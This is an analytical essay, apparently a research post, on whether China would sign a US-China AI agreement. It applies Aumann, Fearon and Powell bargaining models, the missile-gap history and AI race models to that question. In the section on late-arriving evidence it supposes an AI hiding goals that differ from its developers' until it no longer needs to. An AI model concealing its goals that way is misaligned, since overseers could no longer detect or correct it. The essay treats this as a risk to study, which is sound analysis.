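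The theorem describes what happens in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee agreement by 2029. It also applies only to predictions of things that both sides will observe. Washington and Beijing could learn to predict next month's benchmark scores equally well and still disagree about whether the lead will be decisive, if the scores would look much the same either way until takeoff was nearly over.

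Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz later showed that two observers can see the same endless evidence and still disagree about the underlying question. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey, explains their result with a question that has two possible answers and an endless series of signals about which is right. The observers end up agreeing if both are certain how the signals relate to the answer, but a slight doubt on each side about what the signals mean can prevent them from ever agreeing.

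When an observer is sure what the signals mean, each new one changes the odds again, and the changes add up without limit. When the observer isn't sure, all that matters in the end is what share of the signals pointed each way:

final odds = initial odds × (likelihood of that share if the claim is true / likelihood of that share if it is false)

The fraction in brackets settles at a fixed number, so the entire record counts as one piece of evidence. If Beijing thought a long run of alarming American reports was only 1.5 times as likely if the lead will be decisive as if it won't, ten years of such reports would raise its estimate of the chance of a decisive lead only from 10 to 14 per cent.

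Two observers who have only slight doubts about the signals they see may still reach similar beliefs if those signals come out roughly as they expected. Beijing's doubts about American announcements are larger than that, so Washington would need evidence that doesn't depend on American honesty to persuade it.

### Reasons to mislead and reasons not to listen

If Washington wants China to sign, it has an incentive to make the American lead sound as large as possible. Beijing knows this, so it would struggle to tell a true warning from a bluff. A government that seems frightened is likely to get worse terms, so Chinese leaders who feared the American lead would have reason to hide their fear. The two sides could then agree about the lead without either realising it.

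Governments can also deceive themselves. Aumann reports a remark by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. A Chinese leader might disregard evidence that China will soon be unable to defend its interests for both reasons, since it would be unpleasant to learn and would conflict with years of policy built on the belief that China can catch up through its own efforts. Americans who support export controls have a similar reason to believe that those controls have secured a lasting lead, and people who want a deal have a reason to believe that China will accept one.

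### Evidence that arrives too late

Even if the evidence would eventually persuade Beijing, takeoff might end before it does. In the 18-month takeoff that Gan modelled, the leader makes half its progress in the last three months, so the most striking evidence would come near the end.

Suppose a new demonstration appeared every six months during such a takeoff. If Beijing gave each one the full factor of five, its estimate would pass 50 per cent in month 12, leaving six months to negotiate an agreement and put inspectors in place. If it gave each one a factor of 1.5, its estimate would not pass 50 per cent until month 36, long after takeoff had finished.

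Evidence about loss of control could come later still. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that some failures may become obvious only after it is too late (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). An AI that realised its goals differed from its developers' might hide this until it no longer needed to. Beijing could then mistake a lack of incidents for evidence that AI was safe.

### The missile gap

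For about four years during the Cold War, the United States believed that it was falling behind in missiles when it was ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have 100 such missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

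President Eisenhower doubted that a missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. But the flights were secret and covered only part of the Soviet Union, so he couldn't use the photographs to reassure the public. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the army and navy did. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more Soviet territory, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

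This history gives some support to people who expect beliefs to converge. The Americans eventually learned the truth from their own cameras, without having to trust Khrushchev. Their error was also the kind Plan A needs, because they thought they were behind when they were ahead. Beijing could similarly overestimate the American lead.

But the correction took four years. By the time Washington learned that the missile gap did not exist, it had sped up its own missile programmes, and it did not reverse course. Missile launchers are also large and stay in one place, so satellites can photograph them, whereas the speed of research inside an AI company is much harder to observe.

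### What "AI 2027" predicted about China

The critic claims to have predicted China's response better than "AI 2027" did, but the post doesn't list the critic's predictions, so readers can't compare the two from it. "AI 2027" came out in April 2025 and made specific claims about Chinese policy in 2026, so readers can at least check those.

Manuel reposted the scenario's mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, China's leader has long distrusted software companies and prefers manufacturing. Hawks in the Communist Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race towards AGI, and the leader commits fully to AI. The government begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a single group led by the fictional company "DeepCent", and a huge data centre goes up beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

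| Prediction for 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Correct: most estimates in months fall between four and eight |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Close: about 10% of the compute produced since 2022 |
| China relies partly on smuggled chips | Correct |
| Beijing starts to nationalise AI research and merge the companies' work | No public sign of it |
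| Over 80% of new chips go to a single site | No public sign of it |
| Chinese intelligence prepares to steal the best American model | Unclear |

The scenario was largely right about China's position in the race. Chip smuggling has continued, for example. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a late-November Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres had some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China. Chinese access to Mythos is suspected, but it is still unclear whether China has stolen a model, which doesn't happen in the scenario until February 2027.

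*AI 2027* did much worse at predicting how Beijing would respond. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the most obvious real counterpart to the scenario's DeepCent, was raising at least $12 billion in October with backing from Tencent. Investors would hardly put in that much if they expected the state to take the company over. The number of Chinese developers has also grown. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own large language models.

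Specialists on China describe much the same thing. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the competition among Chinese AI companies brutal, and Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the government's approach as "managed pluralism". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. Beijing has also hesitated over the H200 chip, whereas the government in the scenario takes every chip it can get.

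There are some fair defences of the scenario. It has China wake up some 15 months after publication, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts this in early 2027, at about the same time as the US government. AI has also advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted. Its authors' first grading put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a July update by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised this to about 75 per cent. The 15 months would become 20 at 75 per cent of the pace, ending in December 2026, or 23 at 65 per cent, ending in March 2027. Beijing might also have started a secret project, though it would struggle to hide a merger of its best researchers while their companies were competing in public.

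However, the slower pace may not explain why the prediction hasn't come true. When Beijing wakes up in the scenario, AI is speeding up the leading American company's algorithmic progress by about 50 per cent. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that a similar speed-up had happened by the autumn of 2026, yet China's visible policy hadn't changed. But METR didn't publish its estimate until November, so Beijing may not have known about the speed-up.

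On the evidence so far, the critic is right that "AI 2027" expected Beijing to respond sooner and more dramatically than it has. This is only one case, and events in early 2027 could still change that judgment. The authors' own grading doesn't settle the question, because it covers only 2025 and doesn't score Chinese policy. But the scenario's technical forecasts held up fairly well apart from the pace, so its authors understood AI better than Beijing's reaction to it.

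### What could bring beliefs together

The calculation with two governments also shows that it might not take much evidence to change Beijing's mind. Three demonstrations, each independent of the others, would raise its estimate from 10 per cent to 93 per cent if it gave them full weight, but it is difficult to find evidence that Beijing would treat that way.

An accident inside China would give Beijing evidence that its own investigators could examine. A fictional scenario in ChinaTalk describes a milder case, in which a future Chinese model, GLM 6, alarms Beijing enough that it introduces stricter licensing and tests new models for hacking ability. The scenario is a reasonable guess, and it shows that Beijing could come to share American fears and still deal with them domestically.

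Incidents abroad may already have had some effect. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. This is some evidence that the two sides' beliefs about the danger of AI are converging, but little evidence on whether Beijing has come to fear being second.

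Independent testing would address that fear more directly. Chinese researchers could test American models themselves, or both governments could accept the results of an institute in a third country. But American companies would have to give the testers access to unreleased models, and Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank access even to Mythos. Another obstacle is that Chinese developers lack advanced chips for safety evaluation, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

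Mathematical results take less access to verify. Anyone with enough training can check a proof, whoever wrote it, so a sceptic in Beijing has no reason to discount the autumn's results as marketing. A series of such proofs in different fields would be hard to dismiss. Still, they show what a model can do in mathematics, but not how quickly its successor will arrive or whether the United States could turn it into power over China.

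Regular contact between the two sides' scientists and officials would come closest to the repeated exchanges in Aumann's theorem. In the interview, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs were in constant touch even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side calling each other all the time. But the wartime allies already agreed that they had to defeat Germany, and Kokotajlo is describing how a deal would work once both governments wanted one. Scientists could start talking before then, but they would know less than officials about their governments' plans and have less power to change them.

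The United States could also publish its research without waiting for China. One commenter under the critic's post points out that if the United States carried out Plan A alone, China would learn at once what American AI could do. The commenter worries that China would then be free to build the dangerous designs that the Americans had rejected. Publication would be the clearest proof that China was behind, but it would also give China the algorithms that Kokotajlo expects to attract it to a deal, helping it catch up before it had signed anything.

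## When both sides would prefer a deal to a race

Two governments can disagree about who would win a race and still both prefer a deal. Whether they do depends on how far apart their estimates are and how much money and risk each expects a race to involve. The standard way to work this out comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting harms both sides and they could have agreed on the same outcome without it. Racing to build superintelligence also uses up money and risks losing control of the AI, so the same question applies.

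### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because fighting wastes $40. But if both people feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

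To apply this to AI, suppose the winner of the race takes everything that depends on who wins, a stake worth 1. Let p_U be Washington's estimate of the probability that the United States wins, and p_C Beijing's estimate of that same probability. Let c_U and c_C be the losses the United States and China each expect from racing, as fractions of the stake. A deal gives the United States a share x of the stake and China the rest.

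Racing is worth p_U − c_U to Washington, which therefore accepts a deal if

x ≥ p_U − c_U

Beijing thinks it will win with probability 1 − p_C, so racing is worth 1 − p_C − c_C to it. It accepts if its share, 1 − x, is at least that much, which means

x ≤ p_C + c_C

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

p_U − p_C ≤ c_U + c_C

For both sides to prefer a deal to a race, their disagreement about America's chances of winning must be no bigger than their combined losses from racing. If they agree exactly on those chances, the disagreement is zero, and some deal is always better for both.

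| Washington's estimate | Beijing's estimate | Cost to US, China | Least the US accepts | Most China lets it have | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Yes |

### Agreeing about the lead worsens China's terms

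In the top row, Washington wants at least 0.8 of the stake and Beijing will let it have no more than 0.7. If new evidence then persuades Beijing that the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, Beijing will accept worse terms and a deal becomes possible. But Washington's minimum hasn't changed, so any deal leaves China with at most 0.2.

This is a problem for the argument that China will sign because it is losing, since the winning side has little reason to offer an equal split. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, Washington would accept one only if it expected racing to do it harm worth at least 0.4 of the stake. Plan A's division of compute is a little easier for Washington to accept, because it would give the United States about 64 per cent of the two countries' combined compute. If compute were all that mattered, expected harm worth 0.26 of the stake would be enough.

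China is even harder to satisfy if it is confident of winning. If it thinks the United States has only a 30 per cent chance of winning and that racing would reduce its own payoff by 0.1, it values racing at 0.6 and would refuse even an equal split. Many of the Chinese experts who expect to catch up may think roughly this way. Those who do would see Plan A as a demand that China make concessions in a race it is going to win.

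### Shared fear can replace agreement about the lead

Raising the cost of racing also makes a deal possible, and on better terms for China. If both costs in the first example rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the two sides disagree about America's chances as much as before, the US share can be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. That leaves China 20 to 30 per cent.

China can get a better deal if the United States is the side that is afraid. If Washington's cost rises to 0.3 and Beijing's stays at 0.1, China can get 30 to 40 per cent. If Beijing becomes afraid instead, China can get only 10 to 20 per cent.

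Fear of losing control of AI could lead both governments to prefer a deal. Suppose that racing has no other drawback, and that each government considers losing control as bad as losing to the other. If Washington is 90 per cent sure of winning as long as humans keep control, it would accept an equal split once it put the chance of losing control at 44 per cent or more. Beijing, if as confident as in the previous section, would accept one at 29 per cent or more. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, racing is worth 0.45 to Washington and 0.35 to Beijing, as the last row of the table shows. Both would then prefer an equal split, worth 0.5 to each, even though each still expects to beat the other.

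Most people would consider losing control of AI worse than losing to another country. If each government thought the gap between loss of control and defeat was as large as the gap between defeat and victory, the thresholds would drop to 21 per cent for Washington and 12 per cent for Beijing. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not, which puts his estimate well above all these thresholds, but neither government has shown that it agrees with him. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

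The size of the stake matters too, because the damage from racing is measured as a fraction of it. If winning were worth half as much and racing did the same damage, each fraction in the first example would double to 0.2, and a deal would become possible. The argument from obsolescence relies on Beijing believing the stake is enormous. A larger stake gives China more to lose, but it also makes both countries more willing to accept a given amount of damage for a chance to win.

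In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. If he is right, the stake is smaller. If both governments shared his view, the costs of racing would look larger by comparison, but the governments would also have less reason to go to the trouble of making a deal.

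### What the model assumes

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side likes to gamble, so each would rather have half the stake for certain than a coin toss for all of it. The stake can be divided as finely as necessary.

The last of these looks doubtful for AI, since two countries can't each have half of a decisive advantage. Fearon answers that states can usually divide something else, by paying each other or linking the dispute to other issues. His examples are the United States buying Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families holding lotteries for construction contracts to avoid wars among themselves. Compute and access to models are easy enough to divide. Domestic politics is more often the obstacle to a compromise. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute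 over who should be king of Spain, and presumably nobody proposed a compromise in which the candidates alternated.

The assumption that leaders don't prefer to gamble is also less safe here than usual. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred to gamble on war, with Hitler as a possible exception. But a government that expected any available deal to leave it powerless might choose to race even with a small chance of winning.

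The model also treats each country as a single rational actor and leaves out the burden of carrying out the deal. Inspections cost money and expose secrets. In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into both. Even a small burden can rule out a deal. If compliance made the deal in the second row of the table worth 0.06 less to each side, Washington would need at least 0.76 and Beijing would concede at most 0.74, leaving no bargaining range.

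### Missing a deal that exists

Even when there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to a race, they may fail to agree on one. Suppose both put America's chance of winning at 60 per cent and racing would do 0.1 of damage to the United States, so a race is worth 0.5 to Washington. Washington doesn't know whether the damage to China would be 0.05 or 0.3, and considers the two equally likely. If it asks for a share of 0.65, Beijing will accept either way. If it asks for 0.9, Beijing will accept only if its damage would be 0.3, and otherwise the two countries will race. Asking for 0.9 is therefore worth 0.7 to Washington on average, which is better than a certain 0.65, but it creates an even chance of a race that both sides wanted to avoid.

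Beijing can't prevent this by announcing its costs, because it would say they were low whether or not they were. Fearon proves that in bargaining like this, statements that can be made without penalty generally leave the demand unchanged. It would help if the United States feared a race more. If racing cost it 0.3, asking for 0.9 would get it only 0.6 on average, so Washington would settle for the safe 0.65.

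Fearon illustrates the same problem with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Their estimates of Japan's chance of winning differed by nearly 0.5, so only a very destructive war could have left a bargaining range. The Japanese knew much more than the Russians did about how good Japan's reformed army was. But the Russians wouldn't have believed the Japanese if they had told them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. Washington would have similar trouble proving how capable its unreleased models are, since a demonstration detailed enough to convince Beijing might also help China copy them.

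### The commitment problem

A deal can fail even when both sides have complete information, because one of them expects the other to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In many disputes, people keep their promises because they will have to deal with each other again, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. A decisive advantage in AI could also leave the other side unable to retaliate.

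Fearon's condition for a self-enforcing deal can be adapted to AI. Let p_first be the US chance of winning if it secretly restarts development first, and p_second its chance if China does. A deal holds only if the US share, x, is at least p_first − c_U and at most p_second + c_C, where c_U and c_C are each side's cost of racing. Suppose the chances are 0.95 and 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. The United States would cheat if its share were below 0.85, and China would cheat if the US share were above 0.7, so no deal would hold, even if both sides would gain from one that did. Good inspections could solve this by catching cheating before either side got far ahead. If they brought the two chances to 0.92 and 0.8, any US share between 0.82 and 0.9 would work.

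The other version of the problem arises when power is shifting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when one side's expected payoff from fighting will grow by more than fighting would destroy. Suppose that America would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a confrontation today and a 90 per cent chance after takeoff, and that a confrontation would destroy a fifth of the stake. If China confronts America now, it can expect 40 per cent of what is left, or 0.32 of the original stake. If it waits, America could later get 0.72 by fighting and would accept nothing less, so China could get at most 0.28. America might promise China more, but once it was much stronger it would have every reason to break that promise.

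For states that care about the long run, Powell's condition for this to happen is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stake that fighting destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If a confrontation destroyed half the stake or more, no shift in power would be large enough. The danger therefore comes mainly from limited ways of acting early, such as sabotage, and not from nuclear war.

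This is the same as the fear of obsolescence. Fearon says that a declining state may attack because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He also says that such wars can happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. Plan A aims to have Beijing believe that America is about to become far stronger, but that belief could make Beijing less willing to trust an American promise. Powell's reading of 1939 gives a reason not to expect too much from better information. Britain and France made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted, and Britain went to war after becoming confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

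The terms of a deal can help with this. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because that makes its promises easier to believe. This is a good argument for Washington to give up its lead in algorithms by sharing them, but it would then have to worry about what China would do with them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The result was a war that neither side wanted. Powell's analysis suggests that giving things up in small steps is safer, because each step changes the balance of power only a little. This is easier to do with chips, which can be handed over gradually, than with algorithms, which a country can't take back once it has published them.

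During a pause, the United States would lose ground, because growing compute would help China catch up if it cheated. Gan finds that inspections could deter cheating until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both countries did safety research that the other could verify. If inspections cost twice as much as Gan assumes, no voluntary pause would work, even at the start.

Gan also finds that a pause is harder to enforce when the two sides are closer to equal. If China were still six months behind but had as much compute as the United States, it could catch up during a US pause in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving China more compute would therefore make Beijing more interested in a deal, but it would also make the deal harder for Washington to trust.

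### A pause that leaves the leader ahead

Game theorists disagree about what kind of problem the AI race is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with less safety than they would like. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to pause if it could be sure that the other would too. If trust were the only problem, the two countries should be able to solve it by talking, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that just two states would fail to do so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon combine the two views in one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

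In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which of these games the two countries are playing depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Each country either pauses, which is safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

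There are four possible results. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause because racing is too dangerous. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The formulas in the appendix show how much fear each country needs to prefer a deal to a race. The table below applies them to a winner-take-all race in which there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. It expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

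| | Countries level | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower does | 1.6 | Always |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Follower pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.8 |

When the leader is well ahead, it will pause whatever the follower does once losing control would be at least as bad as winning would be good. The follower won't pause until losing control would be 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower doesn't, which produces Subversion. Followers may be less reckless in practice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

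In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause doesn't involve sharing anything. If both countries pause, the leader still has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance rises from 10 per cent to 33. A moratorium alone would therefore make the follower safer but leave it likely to lose, which explains why their result appears to contradict Kokotajlo's rule that whoever is falling behind has more reason to deal.

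Guaranteeing the follower a share of the stake changes the result. Suppose losing control is as bad as winning is good. In the same equations, racing against a paused leader is then worth 0.23 to the follower, and racing against a paused follower is worth 0.68 to the leader. Any deal that guaranteed the follower between 23 and 32 per cent of the stake, and the leader the rest, would therefore be better for both than cheating. Fearon's model gives a similar answer. China would have a reason to sign, but its share would be much less than half.

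An analysis of treaties enforced through AI chips starts from the opposite assumption. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss chips with a built-in processor that can prove what they have been used for. They count an equal agreement as worth 1 to each country and losing the race as worth nothing. If winning is worth U, a catastrophe has probability r, and the country that cheats first wins with probability w, then neither cheats as long as

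U × (1 − r) × w < 1

With U at 1.5 and r at 10 per cent, the deal holds unless a side that cheats has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that chips that can report violations quickly would probably keep the chance below that.

They treat joining the deal as a similar choice, except that one country starts ahead. They say that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join "given plausible values". With the values in their basic case, though, the leader would prefer to race, because racing is worth 1.08 times as much as the deal (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). The risk of catastrophe would have to be about 17 per cent before the leader would join. For a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would have to be 26 per cent, or 44 per cent if winning is worth twice as much as the deal. That last figure matches the one for an equal split in the adapted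 Fearon model, because both calculations then describe the same choice.

In this model, the follower is the one that wants to sign, consistent with Kokotajlo's rule, because the deal would make it the leader's equal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. So the rule holds for a deal that shares the benefits of AI, but it may not hold for one that only stops both countries where they are.

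Both models probably make cooperation look somewhat easier than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would rather lose to other humans than to AI, which makes racing more tempting than it is in their formula. Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries consider losing control equally bad. They argue that governments are becoming more worried about it, but most of their evidence comes from Western experts, polls and institutions. If Washington became much more worried than Beijing, the likely result in their model would be Subversion.

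### Knowing too much about a rival

The argument for a deal assumes that it helps for Beijing to see the American lead clearly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, each team's score rises with its ability and falls with the safety precautions it takes. The team with the highest score wins, and disaster is more likely the fewer precautions that team has taken.

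Suppose two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster, and the difference in their abilities can be up to twice the most a team could gain by cutting safety. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own ability, the risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both abilities, it is 42 per cent. Teams that find out they are close together cut safety to stay in front, while a team that finds out it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

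The result depends on how hostile the teams are and on the smallest advantage being enough to win. When teams are less hostile, open information can be safer than private information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for luck and finds that revealing capabilities may lead rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or more if they learn they are close. In an earlier version of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues found open information more dangerous than private information only when small leads were highly decisive, and usually safer when more luck was involved. Kreps, in the volume with Fearon's chapter, also thinks openness would help, because the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do.

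If the American lead is large, Washington can reveal it to Beijing with less danger. If the lead is only a few months and both governments think that could be decisive, openness might lead both to take more risks. Secrecy is risky too, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. A more dangerous race is also worse for both sides, which widens the range of deals they would both prefer to racing, but only if they recognise the danger.

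## What the deal would ask of Beijing and what it could do instead

Even if China's leaders believed that they were losing the race and that losing would be ruinous, they would still have to decide whether signing was better than their other options. Plan A would give the United States access to Chinese data centres, chip factories and research, and a way to shut down much of China's computing. China would give up far less under several of the alternatives.

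### What Plan A would require

Under Plan A, each government would first declare where its AI chips are and move them into licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A predicts the two governments would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia.

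China might struggle to meet that standard even if it were honest. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, about a third of its AI compute was smuggled in. If officials declared all the rest, they would still have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled chips, without useful records from the smugglers. Kokotajlo raised this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview. Beijing could want a deal but fail to convince Washington, because Beijing itself wouldn't know where the missing chips were.

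The standard is also less equal than it sounds. According to Forethought, Plan A expects the United States to hold 80 per cent of the world's AI compute before a deal, and China 8 per cent. If each side hid 1.5 per cent of its own, the United States would have ten times as much hidden compute as China, equal to 15 per cent of China's total compute. Plan A estimates that a secret Chinese project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though an American one could presumably go faster.

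Inspection would cost little. The first monitoring hardware would take a few billion dollars, and later monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. The loss of secrecy would be a much bigger problem. China's armed forces would have to either declare their chips, which would bring in American inspectors, or leave them out of the count and break the agreement. Friedman adds that the two sides would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps would let governments read almost everything people say to AI systems. The Chinese government might not mind having that power at home, but it would want to be very sure that the Americans couldn't read the same traffic.

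Joint control of new chips conflicts most directly with self-reliance. Chip factories in both countries, including those of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, could sell only to licensed customers, and foreign auditors would check compliance. China has spent heavily so that no other government can decide which chips it gets, and Plan A would give Washington a say in that again. In return, China would get far more compute. Beijing faced a small version of this choice when Washington offered it Nvidia's H200 chips. It chose independence over compute, though it probably did not believe that superintelligence was near. Besides limiting purchases, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to exclude the chips from subsidy programmes, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

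Open research would suit China better, since it has more to learn. But companies would have to keep publishing how they train their models, and Kokotajlo wants the public to know exactly what values developers put into those models. Chinese models have to obey censorship rules, so publishing the training methods would show Chinese and foreign readers what the Party wants its AI to avoid saying.

Plan A would also stop companies from releasing advanced open-weight models, because Kokotajlo worries that terrorists could download them and remove their safeguards. The ban would hurt the many Chinese developers of open models that Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* covers, but it is probably the easiest term to negotiate away. Kokotajlo wrote in reply to the critic that Plan A "would still work OK" without it, and Chinese regulators were already considering limits on foreign access to their best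 models.

The strangest requirement is that each side must be able to destroy the other's new compute. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. New data centres would also go up in third countries, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that either government could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo is open to other host countries, but China would still be placing its most valuable new industry on the territory of an American ally or somewhere else within American reach.

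This threat would affect the two countries unequally. Each keeps a reserve of compute as large as its stock before the deal, beyond the other's reach. If both sides carried out the threat in 2040, only these reserves would remain, and China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The critic sees an advantage for China, because its economy might depend less on AI chips and so suffer less from losing them. China could both suffer less economically and fall further behind in compute, but leaders who signed because they feared coming second in AI would worry most about falling behind. They would also have to consider the critic's point that an unstable American president might carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI.

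Around 2040 in the scenario, governments give trustworthy AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The Communist Party's rule rests on its command of the army, so it seems very unlikely to agree to that. But it wouldn't have to agree in 2029, and it could accept the inspections of the 2030s while intending to refuse the handover.

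### Three other designs

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would prohibit more and share less. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so no Chinese company could repeat even that run. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Existing models could stay in use.

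Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit four years from now could match one that used 81 times as much computing today. To check that nobody is doing forbidden research, governments would interview scientists and encourage whistleblowers. Beijing might find foreign interviews with its AI researchers harder to accept than foreign engineers in its data centres.

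The draft would make the United States and China the first two members of the council that runs the agreement, which would appeal to Beijing because America's allies couldn't outvote it at the start. But the halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one.

How a halt would end matters a great deal to the country that is behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what conditions must be met before AI development can safely go further. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest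 time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

A right to leave would make signing less risky for Beijing, but Washington would have it too. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead and that neither side can switch off the other's chips. The United States could therefore wait out the pause, give notice and resume development while still ahead. Finke also imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO. If China wanted the limits to end, it could be alone against 32 countries, depending on how the new organisation made decisions.

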